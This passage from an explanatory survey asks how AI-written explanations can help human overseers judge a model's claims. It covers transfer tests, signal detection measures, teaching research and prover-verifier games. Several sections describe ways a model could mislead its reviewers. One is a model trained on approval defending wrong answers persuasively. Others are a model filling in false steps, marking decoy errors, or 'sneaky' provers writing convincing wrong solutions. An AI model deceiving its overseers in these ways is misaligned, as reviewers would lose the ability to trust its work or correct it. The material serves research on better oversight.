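The results were quite different when Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other students questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Students who read a model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers and 35.0% for those who saw probabilities. They also accepted more of its correct answers. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the answer-only group and 47.0% for the probability group. Written explanations may suit verbal arguments better than visual patterns, because the reader can check each step against the question. The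 probabilities were also less useful here, because the model often gave high probabilities to wrong answers. The two experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so Cohen and colleagues can't tell which difference mattered.

Ratings matched performance more closely in these two experiments than in the one by Palod and colleagues. In both, people scored best with the support they rated highest for clarity, trust and understanding. Ratings can therefore agree with performance, but a developer would have to measure performance to find out whether they do.

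### The transfer test and uplift

In a transfer test, researchers take the explanation away and ask readers to judge cases it did not cover. To test the note about double charges, for example, researchers could randomly divide reviewers into two groups. Both groups would study the faulty program for the same time, but only one would have the note. The researchers would then collect the notes and ask everyone to judge a mix of correct and incorrect repairs proposed for other programs, such as one that issues refunds and one that renews subscriptions.

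The result is the uplift:

uplift = average score with the explanation − average score without it.

Testing the same reviewers before and after they read the note would not be enough, because any improvement from practice would count as an effect of the note.

The meaning of uplift depends on what the comparison group receives. If that group studies the same program without the note, uplift measures what the note adds to studying alone, which is Michie's ultra-strong criterion. If the group also sees the finished repair, uplift measures what the explanation adds to the repair. If the group instead reads an uninformative text of similar length, uplift shows whether the note's content matters.

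In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran this last kind of comparison with language models as readers. The explanations covered why a forecasting model had predicted a certain level of household electricity use. Having text to read raised the readers' confidence, whatever the text contained. In a transfer test, readers who had earlier seen explanations did not judge new forecasts significantly better than readers who had not. Explanations also made readers less likely to flag forecasts based on abnormal data.

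Ai and colleagues ran their transfer test on people. The task was to find one faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few measurements as possible. A good first measurement splits the possible faults in half, whatever its result. If the smaller part contains a share p of the possible faults, the measurement provides

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. An even split provides 1 bit, and a split into a quarter and three quarters provides about 0.81. Participants scored according to the information their choice provided, with the scores rescaled so that the best available choice was worth 1.

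A program learned the strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models then turned these rules into explanations. Model judges scored these explanations higher than ones that a single model had written without help. For two other tasks, the judges also preferred explanations made this way to hand-written templates that had successfully taught people in earlier experiments.

Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 studied examples with feedback on their answers, 62 also read the model-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. Everyone then solved 15 new problems without explanations, five each about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list, which all reward the same strategy. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds (p = .32, .85 and .41), so the highly rated explanations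 gave people no measurable advantage over examples and feedback alone.

In a further, unplanned analysis, Ai and colleagues looked at the 56 people who did best on their first problem. Among these, readers of the expert explanations beat those who learned alone by about one standard deviation on the circuit problems, while readers of the model-written ones did not. The expert explanations stated the central rule briefly, and the model-written ones were longer and more elaborate. The model judges had scored explanations partly on depth and detail, which may be why they preferred text that people found no more useful. However, this was one of several comparisons between small subgroups and needs repeating.

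Other transfer tests have found that people can learn from explanations. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) found that people did not learn from an AI recommendation that came with an explanation, whereas an explanation without a recommendation seemed more promising. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested 628 people on recommending exercise. Some read explanations of why the AI's choice was better than the one a person would probably have made. They later made better decisions on their own than people who had read ordinary justifications.

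A positive uplift is limited evidence about oversight because it is an average over a group and doesn't show that a particular reviewer understood. Participants in the trial by Ai and colleagues also never had to reject a false claim by the model, so even a clear gain would have shown that they diagnosed faults better, but not necessarily that they could oversee the model better.

### Separating better judgment from readier agreement

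Researchers can analyse people's decisions with signal detection theory, as Cai and colleagues did for model judges. The theory assumes that each claim gives the reader an impression of how likely it is to be right. Impressions of correct claims form one bell curve, and impressions of incorrect claims form another that is centred lower but overlaps the first.

What Cai and colleagues called discriminability is usually called sensitivity, written d′. It is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the reader's threshold for accepting a claim, measured from the midpoint between the curves. It measures response bias, and a negative c here means the reader tends to accept claims.

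Suppose three groups of reviewers each judge 100 new claims by a model, half of them correct. A control group has seen no explanation, a second has read a persuasive one, and a third has read one that taught them something. The control group accepts 80% of the correct claims and 40% of the incorrect ones. On a standard bell curve these proportions correspond to 0.84 and −0.25, so d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1.

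| Group | Correct claims accepted | Incorrect claims accepted | Accuracy | Uplift | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% | – | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Persuaded | 46 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 65% | −5 points | 1.1 | −0.86 |
| Taught | 42 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 82% | +12 points | 1.8 | −0.08 |

The persuaded group agrees more often than the control group but is no better or worse at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. A developer who looked only at the correct claims would see acceptance rise from 80% to 92% and might think the persuasive explanation was the better of the two.

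The persuaded group's accuracy is lowest here because half of the claims are wrong. If 90% were correct and the reviewers behaved the same way, accuracy would be 78.0% for the control group, 86.6% for the persuaded group and 83.6% for the taught group. The persuaded group would then have the highest accuracy, although d′ would be unchanged for all three. A transfer test that uses a good model's claims in their natural proportions can therefore favour persuasion, even with new cases and a control group.

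Agreeing more is sometimes sensible. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) points out that a tendency to accept advice improves people's results when the AI is more accurate than they are. How readily people should accept claims also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. Suppose that 90 of 100 claims are correct, and that accepting a wrong claim does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. If rejecting a correct claim counts as one unit of harm, the persuaded group's mistakes would total about 69 units, the control group's 58 and the taught group's about 34. Persuasion would then have been worse than no explanation.

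The same calculation casts doubt on the conclusion by Palod and colleagues that only explanations arguing both for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their published acceptance rates give a d′ of about 0.2 for people who saw only the answer, 0.4 for those who read a one-sided argument, 0.5 for those who read both sides and 0.6 for those who read R1's own reasoning. People who read R1's reasoning therefore distinguished right from wrong at least as well as those who read both sides. The difference lies in c, which reflects readiness to accept an answer. It stayed near −0.2 with both sides but fell to about −0.4 with R1's reasoning or a one-sided argument. Two-sided explanations were still useful because they did not make people readier to accept answers.

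Explanations can also make overseers too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that longer records of how an AI system reached a recommendation made AI models acting as overseers more likely to reject it, even when it was sound. In that paper, a negative value of c, the measure of response bias, means a tendency to reject, because the overseer's task was to detect errors rather than correct answers. Comparing studies therefore requires checking how each one defines c.

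### Choosing the cases, the delay and the number of readers

A test needs many wrong claims to measure how often readers catch them. If a model errs 5% of the time, 100 of its ordinary claims will include only about five errors. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, and Cohen and colleagues made 40% wrong. Readers may become more suspicious if they notice so many errors, but every group sees the same mix of right and wrong claims, so researchers can still compare d′ across groups.

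Wrong claims can come from the model itself or from researchers who insert errors, as Lim and colleagues did. Researchers know where the inserted errors are, which makes scoring easy. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own errors if the model has learned from approval training which mistakes people miss. A test of such a model's explanations should include the wrong answers it defends most convincingly.

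The cases must also be neither too easy nor too hard. The undergraduates in the trial by Zhu and colleagues already judged 83.6% of answers correctly, so explanations had little room to help. Most people working alone could not solve the puzzles that Cohen and colleagues chose. A short test beforehand lets researchers choose suitable cases and see whether an explanation helps beginners or only people who are already competent.

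New cases can differ from the explained one by a little or a lot. After reading the note about double charges, a reviewer might judge a repair to a refund program with the same fault, or to a payment program that loses its identifiers in a crash. The test should also include cases where the lesson doesn't apply. A reviewer who has only memorised "make the attempts share an identifier" may accept that repair even when the double charge comes from a customer pressing the "pay" button twice, which it would not fix.

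Testing people immediately is convenient, but they may still remember the wording of the explanation. Ai and colleagues tested people straight after the lessons, and Buçinca and colleagues say they studied only short-term effects. An overseer may not meet a similar case for weeks, so a delayed test is more realistic, although some participants will drop out and others will learn about the subject elsewhere. Researchers could test half of each group immediately and the other half a month later, so that the first test does not serve as practice for the second.

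Small samples are the most common weakness in these experiments. Even in the worked example, where the taught group did much better than the control group, the difference in d′ is about 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.4, so it could still be due to chance. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, each d′ has a standard error of nearly 0.2, which is too large to rank the types of explanation reliably. The trial by Ai and colleagues compared 40 people with 62, which gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.57 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

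Collecting more judgments from the same people helps less than recruiting more people, because someone who trusts the model on one case will tend to trust it on the next. If each person makes m judgments, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person, then

effective number of judgments = total number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

For example, 20 people who each judge four wrong answers make 80 judgments. If ρ is 0.2, these provide only as much information as 50 independent judgments. The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues had groups of this size. Treating all 80 judgments in each group as independent would give a p-value of about .002 for the difference in recovery, far below the .055 in the revised paper.

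Estimating d′ for individual readers is harder still. If someone accepts all the correct claims or none of the incorrect ones, the formula gives an infinite value. A common correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends, adds a half to the number accepted and one to the number of claims. With this correction, a reader who judges four correct and four incorrect claims without a mistake has a d′ of about 2.6, and a single mistake lowers it to 1.8. That drop is as large as the difference between the taught group and the control group, so a test of eight claims can't show whether an individual reader has understood.

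## What research on teaching says an explanation should contain

A transfer test can show that one explanation taught readers more than another, but it reveals little about how to write a good one. Educational psychologists have spent more than forty years comparing ways to present a solution, mostly in mathematics and science, and then testing how well students do without help. Their results apply to explaining a task and have little bearing on explaining a model's own behaviour. Many could become rules for how a model sets out its explanations, or for what it is rewarded for in training.

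### Worked examples and working memory

A worked example is a problem with its complete step-by-step solution. John Sweller and Graham Cooper studied worked examples in five experiments on algebra, published in 1985. In notes on the paper, Matuschak traces the idea to research on chess, which suggested that experts rely on recognising familiar kinds of position. Psychologists use the term schema for a remembered type of problem and the moves that suit it. In Sweller and Cooper's first experiment, more experienced students remembered equations better and more easily distinguished equations that looked alike but needed different methods.

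In the other experiments, some students alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar problem, while others solved every problem themselves. Students who studied examples spent less time on practice, then solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. They had no such advantage on problems with a different structure.

The usual explanation is that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items. A beginner solving (a + b)/c = d for a compares the equation with the goal, looks for an operation that would bring the two closer, tries it, and keeps track of what remains. This search leaves little room for noticing what kind of equation it is, or why multiplying by c should come before subtracting b. A worked example removes the search, so the student can concentrate on why each step suits the equation.

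Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 181 results from 55 studies, which ranged from primary school to university. They measured the effect as

g = (average score with worked examples − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of scores,

with a small correction for sample size. The average g was 0.48, so a typical student who had studied examples scored higher than about 68% of the comparison group.

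Models can write useful worked examples too. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with worked solutions by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's solutions and by 1.85% without help. The difference between ChatGPT's help and the tutors' was not statistically significant.

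A developer could therefore require a model to start from facts the reader can check and give a reason for each step. Sweller and Cooper found no benefit on problems with a different structure, so the explanation should also include the general rule and a case where it does not apply, such as the customer who presses the "pay" button twice.

### One repair written three ways

The faulty part of the shop's program might look like this:

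```
repeat up to three times:
    identifier = a new identifier
    send the payment request with this identifier
    if a reply arrives within five seconds, stop
```

A bare answer gives only the change:

> Move the line that creates the identifier above the "repeat" line.

A full worked example leads from the facts to the change, and then to a test:

1. The payment company charges the customer once for each identifier it receives.
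2. The program creates an identifier inside the loop, so each attempt has a different one.
3. If the reply takes six seconds, the program sends a second request with a second identifier, and the company charges the customer again.
4. A retry must carry the same identifier as the attempt it repeats, so the program has to create the identifier before the loop starts.
5. To test this, hold back the reply for six seconds. The old program produces two charges and the new one produces one.

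A partly completed example leaves the later steps to the reader:

1. The payment company charges the customer once for each identifier it receives.
2. The program creates an identifier inside the loop, so each attempt has a different one.
3. If the reply takes six seconds, the program sends ____, and the company ____.
4. A retry must therefore ____, so the program has to ____.
5. If we hold back the reply for six seconds, the old program produces ____ charges and the new one produces ____.

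A reviewer who knows payment systems well may need only the bare answer. A newcomer could accept it but would learn little. The partly completed version takes longer to read than the full one, but filling in the blanks shows whether the reader has followed and can also expose a mistake. If the repair were the database lock, a reviewer filling in step 5 would have to work out how the lock changed the number of charges, and might realise that it didn't.

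### Readers who explain the steps to themselves

Students learn different amounts from the same worked example. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded a small group of students thinking aloud as they studied mechanics examples. The students who later solved more problems had explained more of the steps to themselves, working out when each step applied and linking it to principles in the textbook. They were also better at noticing when they did not understand, while the weaker students often wrongly believed that they did.

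That experiment could not show that explaining caused the better results, since stronger students may explain more. In a 1994 experiment, Chi and colleagues therefore asked some schoolchildren to explain each line of a passage about blood circulation. Those children learned more than others who read the passage twice.

Later results are less consistent. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when they came with prompts to self-explain. The prompts may have used up time or drawn attention from the solution, but the comparison was between different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. Silke Schworm and Alexander Renkl, in two papers listed by LearnLab, an American centre for research on learning, found that learners explained less to themselves when the examples already contained explanations. A very thorough note could therefore leave a reviewer with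 less to think about.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Less, Explain More*, tested self-explanation by giving 92 American adults a fixed 60 minutes to practise calculus problems. After solving each problem, one group went straight to the next. A second group chose the correct explanation from three options, and a third wrote an explanation, which a language model marked and helped them improve.

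| Group | People | Problems completed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 29 | 58.9 | 75.2% | 84.6% |
| Chose an explanation | 35 | 43.8 | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| Wrote an explanation | 28 | 16.9 | 76.0% | 85.2% |

The final scores did not differ significantly, although the group that wrote explanations had completed fewer than a third as many problems as the group that gave none. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right answer on transfer questions. Some of these questions left out a necessary fact, so the correct answer was "not enough information". On those, people who had practised writing explanations wrote better ones than the group that gave none, by 11.9 percentage points. They also chose the right answer more often, by 9.3 points, but this could easily be due to chance (p = .183).

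An overseer needs to recognise when the evidence is insufficient, so the gain of 11.9 points would be useful if it were reliable. But it was measured with two questions per person and was the only significant result among many comparisons. The published test statistic also implies a p-value of about .04, not the reported .03. A language model scored the explanations, and only the third group had spent an hour revising theirs to satisfy such a model, so they may partly have learned what it rewarded.

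These results do not support asking reviewers to explain every step, but a format could instead ask them one question about the step the conclusion depends on, such as what the payment company does with a second identifier. The answer could also show a developer that the reviewer has not understood, even if answering teaches the reviewer nothing.

### Removing steps gradually

Teachers can move students from studying examples to solving problems by removing a little more of the solution each time, a method called fading. The first example is complete, the second lacks its last step, the third lacks its last two, and so on until the student solves a whole problem alone.

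In 2003 Robert Atkinson, Alexander Renkl and Mary Margaret Merrill reported that fading helped students with similar problems but was less effective for unfamiliar ones. When they combined fading with questions about the principle behind each worked-out step, students made medium to large improvements on both kinds of problem without taking more time. This result does not fit easily with the average effect of self-explanation prompts in the meta-analysis. The mismatch suggests that the kind of question and its place in the lesson matter.

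For overseers, fading would suit faults that recur. The first note a reviewer gets about identifiers could be a full worked example, the second could leave out the test, and the third could ask the reviewer where to look. If a training reward counted the blanks readers fill in correctly, the model could raise its score by leaving easy ones. Scores on a transfer test would be harder to inflate.

### Examples with marked errors

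An example can also show a wrong solution and mark where it fails. Barbieri and colleagues found that correct examples alone had larger effects than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two. Students differ in how much they gain from incorrect examples, but researchers disagree about who benefits. In experiments by Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl, incorrect examples helped students who knew something about the subject, while weaker students needed the errors marked for them. The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples*, a summary for teachers, suggests however that incorrect examples may suit students with little prior knowledge.

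The evidence for struggling students is limited. One of the main trials, by Christina Barbieri and Julie Booth, tested incorrect examples in algebra. The What Works Clearinghouse's review of *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (2026), written for the US government, covers 81 eighth-grade students from that trial. The reviewers accepted the trial only with reservations because many students dropped out.

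Marked errors may help overseers more than these results suggest. Students mostly have to produce solutions on mathematics tests, whereas an overseer has to notice when someone else's solution is wrong. The note about double charges could include the database lock as a tempting repair and show that it fails the delayed-reply test, which would give the reviewer something to look for in the next repair.

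### Why experts need a different explanation

In 2003 Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Paul Chandler and John Sweller reviewed experiments in which help that benefited beginners stopped helping more experienced learners, and sometimes made them do worse. They called this the expertise reversal effect, and their explanation again involves working memory. An expert already has a schema for the problem, so reading a step-by-step solution uses working memory to compare each step with what they already know. A beginner needs those steps because they have no schema.

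This may help explain why Ai and colleagues found that people who did best on their first problem benefited from short expert explanations but not from longer ones written by a model. It also complicates training. Training with proxy readers that all know the same amount would reward explanations suited to that level, and averaging the reward over beginners and experts could favour a compromise that suits neither. A developer could tell the model who the reader is and score each explanation with a proxy reader of that kind.

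The model also needs a way to find out what an overseer knows, and job titles are a poor guide. Kalyuga has tested a quick method in which learners write down only the first step they would take. Before opening the model's explanation, a reviewer could similarly write down what they would check first. Reviewers who would look at the identifiers could then be shown just the answer and the test, while others see the full worked example. All readers should be able to open the omitted steps, because an expert may still need to check them.

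### Feeling taught and being taught

Students are poor judges of which of these formats taught them more. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors with active classes, in which students first worked on problems in groups. The researchers randomly assigned 149 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard to one kind of class, then swapped the groups for a second topic. Both kinds used the same content and handouts.

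Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test after active classes than after lectures, but their sense of how much they had learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower. The Hechinger Report recounts that some told the researchers the active classes felt "disjointed" and that they worried nobody would correct their mistakes. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the fluency of the lectures. Students take the ease of following a clear lecture as a sign that they are learning, while the effort of solving problems feels like failure.

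Students' sense of how much they have learned is not always misleading. In a randomised trial reported in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that medical students, who already had degrees, may be better at judging their own learning. Experienced reviewers might also be better at judging theirs.

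Approval training on the Harvard students' ratings would have favoured the polished lecture, even though the students were asked how much they had learned. A reward also should not penalise an explanation merely because the reader found it hard work, although bad writing can also make an explanation hard to follow.

### Students with AI tutors

In an experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, a chatbot improved students' practice scores but lowered their scores afterwards. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in one of three ways. One group used a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, a second used a version with teachers' input that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only ordinary resources such as the textbook.

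During practice, the standard chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. The hint-giving version largely avoided this loss but did not produce a clear gain. A developer who rewarded the chatbots for practice scores would have favoured both over the textbook, although neither improved exam results.

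Besides giving hints, the second chatbot had information from the teachers about the problems, so its help was probably more accurate too. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference in results came from withholding answers.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, an organisation that works on AI in education, reports a gain from a tutor of this second kind. The trial involved 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classrooms used the Guided Learning feature of Google's model Gemini in about half of their mathematics lessons. Teachers introduced these lessons, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. On a test written and run by an outside organisation, the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect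 could be small.

Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. Students who began with stronger mathematics gained more. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers held the weaker students back. Research on worked examples suggests that beginners may also have needed to see more complete solutions before they could benefit from questions.

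A trial at the University of Maryland appeared to show the opposite. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students, to offer an AI study assistant or not. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections where students had the assistant, and participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

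But only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such a large effect is hard to believe with so few users. If the whole fall in grades came from that 15%, each user's grade would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student almost to the bottom of the class. The assistant may have changed how instructors ran their courses, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance. The study also used grades rather than scores on a common exam. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that the university is still holding off on offering the tool more widely.

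The assistants in the two trials also behaved differently. The Maryland assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had its tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students spent at least 12 hours with Gemini, in lessons that teachers had planned around it. Each trial's results are therefore only weak evidence against the other's, and neither trial isolates the effect of an explanation's content.

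A larger trial gives some support for tutors that make students work first. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and 7,200 students took part over three terms. Most instructors required students to attempt problems and explain their reasoning before seeing answers. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Course evaluations did not detectably change (−0.11 standard deviations, p = .29), so a reward based on students' satisfaction would not have reflected the improvement. The tools varied too much for Li and colleagues to say which features helped.

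Making students work first does not always help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam and gave some of them an AI tutor. Those who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read the textbook without it first. Delaying help for everyone may therefore be too crude, as the expertise reversal effect also suggests.

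Experts' opinions of teaching materials are not a safe reward either. In Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues' *StudentBench* (2026), 2,383 people took a practice test for the GRE, an American exam for admission to postgraduate courses. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test alone. People with AI tutors improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and about as much as those with human tutors. Separately, 51 experienced tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems that the AI models had written. Some models that did poorly in these comparisons taught as well as the human tutors.

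Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies made up for weaker teaching materials. In the mathematics sessions, students whose tutors replied quickly sent more messages, solved more practice problems, and learned more. These are only correlations, and the experiment had no group that practised alone. Still, a developer who trained a model to satisfy a checklist of good teaching could easily miss something that affects how much people learn.

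### How an overseer differs from a student

Students have set aside time to learn and will see the same material again in an exam, but an overseer may have to approve thirty changes in an afternoon and may never see some of the faults in them again. In the calculus experiment, people who wrote explanations took about three and a half minutes per problem, and those who gave none took about one. At those rates, thirty reviews would take an hour and three-quarters instead of half an hour. Self-explanation and fading are therefore easiest to justify for faults that recur or would do serious harm. A short worked example and a good test may be enough for the rest.

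Students can also usually trust the solution, because in most experiments on worked examples, researchers wrote or checked the examples beforehand. But an overseer reads the model's explanation partly to find out whether the model is right. If the model is wrong, a well-written worked example can teach the overseer the wrong schema. A reviewer who merely approves the database lock lets one bad repair through, but a reviewer who comes to believe from the note that database collisions cause double charges may misjudge later repairs as well.

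This creates a conflict between teaching and checking. Worked examples help beginners by removing the need to search for a solution, but beginners then lack the independent answer that made Zhou's judges hard to fool. A partly completed example is a possible compromise. A reviewer who can't find the fault alone may still be able to predict the number of charges in step 5, run the test, and compare the result with both their prediction and the model's claim.

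A dishonest model, or one that training has rewarded for getting approval, could also exploit these formats. It could fill in the false step and leave only true ones blank, or mark a harmless error to draw attention away from a serious one. The overseer's software should therefore choose which steps to hide, preferably at random and after the model has written the whole solution. The software could also insert errors, so that the model does not decide which errors the reviewer practises finding.

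Self-explanation can also mislead people, because they can think of reasons for false claims as well as true ones. Deanna Kuhn and Jared Katz found in 2009 that asking children to explain why something had an effect could make them rely less on the evidence for it. A reviewer who has to explain why a lock would stop the double charges may think of a plausible explanation and believe it. It would be safer to run the delayed-reply test first and ask for the explanation only if the repair passes.

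## Training a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check

A reader who can't solve a problem may still be able to check a solution. Prover-verifier games train one model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check.

The prover's solutions explain a task rather than the model's behaviour. As in approval training, the prover gets a higher reward when the verifier accepts its work. But here the researchers know the correct answers, and they also train the prover to write convincing wrong solutions so that the verifier can learn to reject them.

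### The original game

The idea comes from theoretical computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrustworthy prover argues that the answer to a question is "yes", and a verifier with limited computing power decides whether to believe it. The procedure is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince the verifier when the answer is "no".

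In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks together, a prover and a verifier, to learn a procedure for giving and checking answers. The verifier is rewarded for giving the right answer, and the prover for getting the verifier to say "yes", whatever the right answer is. The two therefore cooperate when the right answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

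In one experiment, each picture was a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue squares containing a plus sign, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the picture, but the prover could see all of it and send a message. The messages had no preset meaning, and the prover learned to use them to send coordinates. If the picture contained a blue plus, the prover sent its position. If not, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

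The verifier might have reached high accuracy in training only by learning to recognise some habit of this prover, without checking anything. To test this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and went on training the prover against it. They also searched directly for messages that would produce a "yes". The verifier still rejected nearly all false claims, whereas another verifier, trained with a prover that always cooperated, rejected none.

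Anil and colleagues also worked out which versions of the game should lead to a good procedure. It depends on who has to commit to a strategy first:

- If the verifier can choose its strategy after seeing the question, it can pick a rule that happens to give the right answer to that question, and never needs to check anything.
- If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any information in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing.
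- If both commit at once, a good procedure is stable, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores the prover.
- If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, every stable outcome is both complete and sound.

The last version works because the verifier has to choose a rule that holds up against the most convincing false message the prover could send.

### From yes-or-no questions to written solutions

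In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to school mathematics problems to improve legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow an output and spot its errors. The prover writes a complete solution, and the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. The prover is a single model prompted to play one of two roles. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

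Checkability is a formal version of legibility, and Kirchner and colleagues define it by two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

The second condition covers only provers of the same kind because the practical question is whether to trust models of a certain size and training.

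Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. In equilibrium, the verifier commits to a way of scoring that takes into account how the prover will best respond in both roles, and neither can gain by changing strategy. If the verifier gave any credit to some wrong solution, for example, the sneaky prover could earn more reward by writing it, and the verifier would then do worse than one that rejected it, so the game would not be in equilibrium.

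The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution, which no real language model can, and training may never reach an equilibrium. The theorem is therefore a reason to design the game this way, but it does not guarantee the result. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues looked for approximate versions of both conditions.

### The training rounds

Training alternates between the two models over several rounds. Each round has three steps:

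1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. They train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The method is much like training a reward model, except that the known answers decide which solution should win, instead of a person's preference.
3. They train a new prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning, assigning it the helpful or the sneaky role at random.

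Both models start each round from their original parameters, so only the collection of solutions carries over. Each new verifier therefore learns from the misleading solutions that earlier verifiers accepted. The prover and the verifier train on separate problems.

Kirchner and colleagues tried several rewards for the prover. The best one uses the verifier's scores for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the batch average. Then

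- if V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1;
- if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role, the reward is V′;
- if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role, the reward is −V′.

A correct solution suits the helpful role, and an incorrect one suits the sneaky role. For example, suppose the prover writes four solutions with values of V′ of 2, 1, 0 and −3:

| V′ | Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
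|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | Incorrect | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | Correct | −1 | −1 |
| −3 | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, only the first solution earns a positive reward. The third is also correct, but it earns no more than the incorrect ones because its score is not above average. This violates the theorem's assumption that any correct solution earns more than any incorrect one in the helpful role. An incorrect solution with a V′ of 0.5 would earn −0.5, more than the third solution earns.

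A reward that satisfied the assumption worked less well. It gave a solution the verifier's score if the solution suited the prover's role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. The sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but took longer to become convincing, and the two roles developed such different styles that a very small model could easily tell which had produced a solution. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. With the better reward, the small model could hardly tell the roles apart by the last round.

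The verifiers became harder to fool as training went on. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with separately trained sneaky provers, which needed more and more training to succeed. Larger verifiers resisted better. When the verifier's initial training used a hundredth as much computation as the prover's, no attack after the first round succeeded within the 8,000 training steps allowed. These results do not establish soundness, since a different attack might still work.

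The relative size of the two models also mattered. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. Asked for the age of someone's father, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful concepts" and then gave an answer in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

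Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, while a verifier very similar to the prover makes mistakes the prover can easily predict. They could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If their explanation is right, a developer would have to choose a new proxy reader as models improve, and couldn't just use the best model available.

### What people could judge in 45 seconds

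For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover solely to reach correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, included several methods for each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

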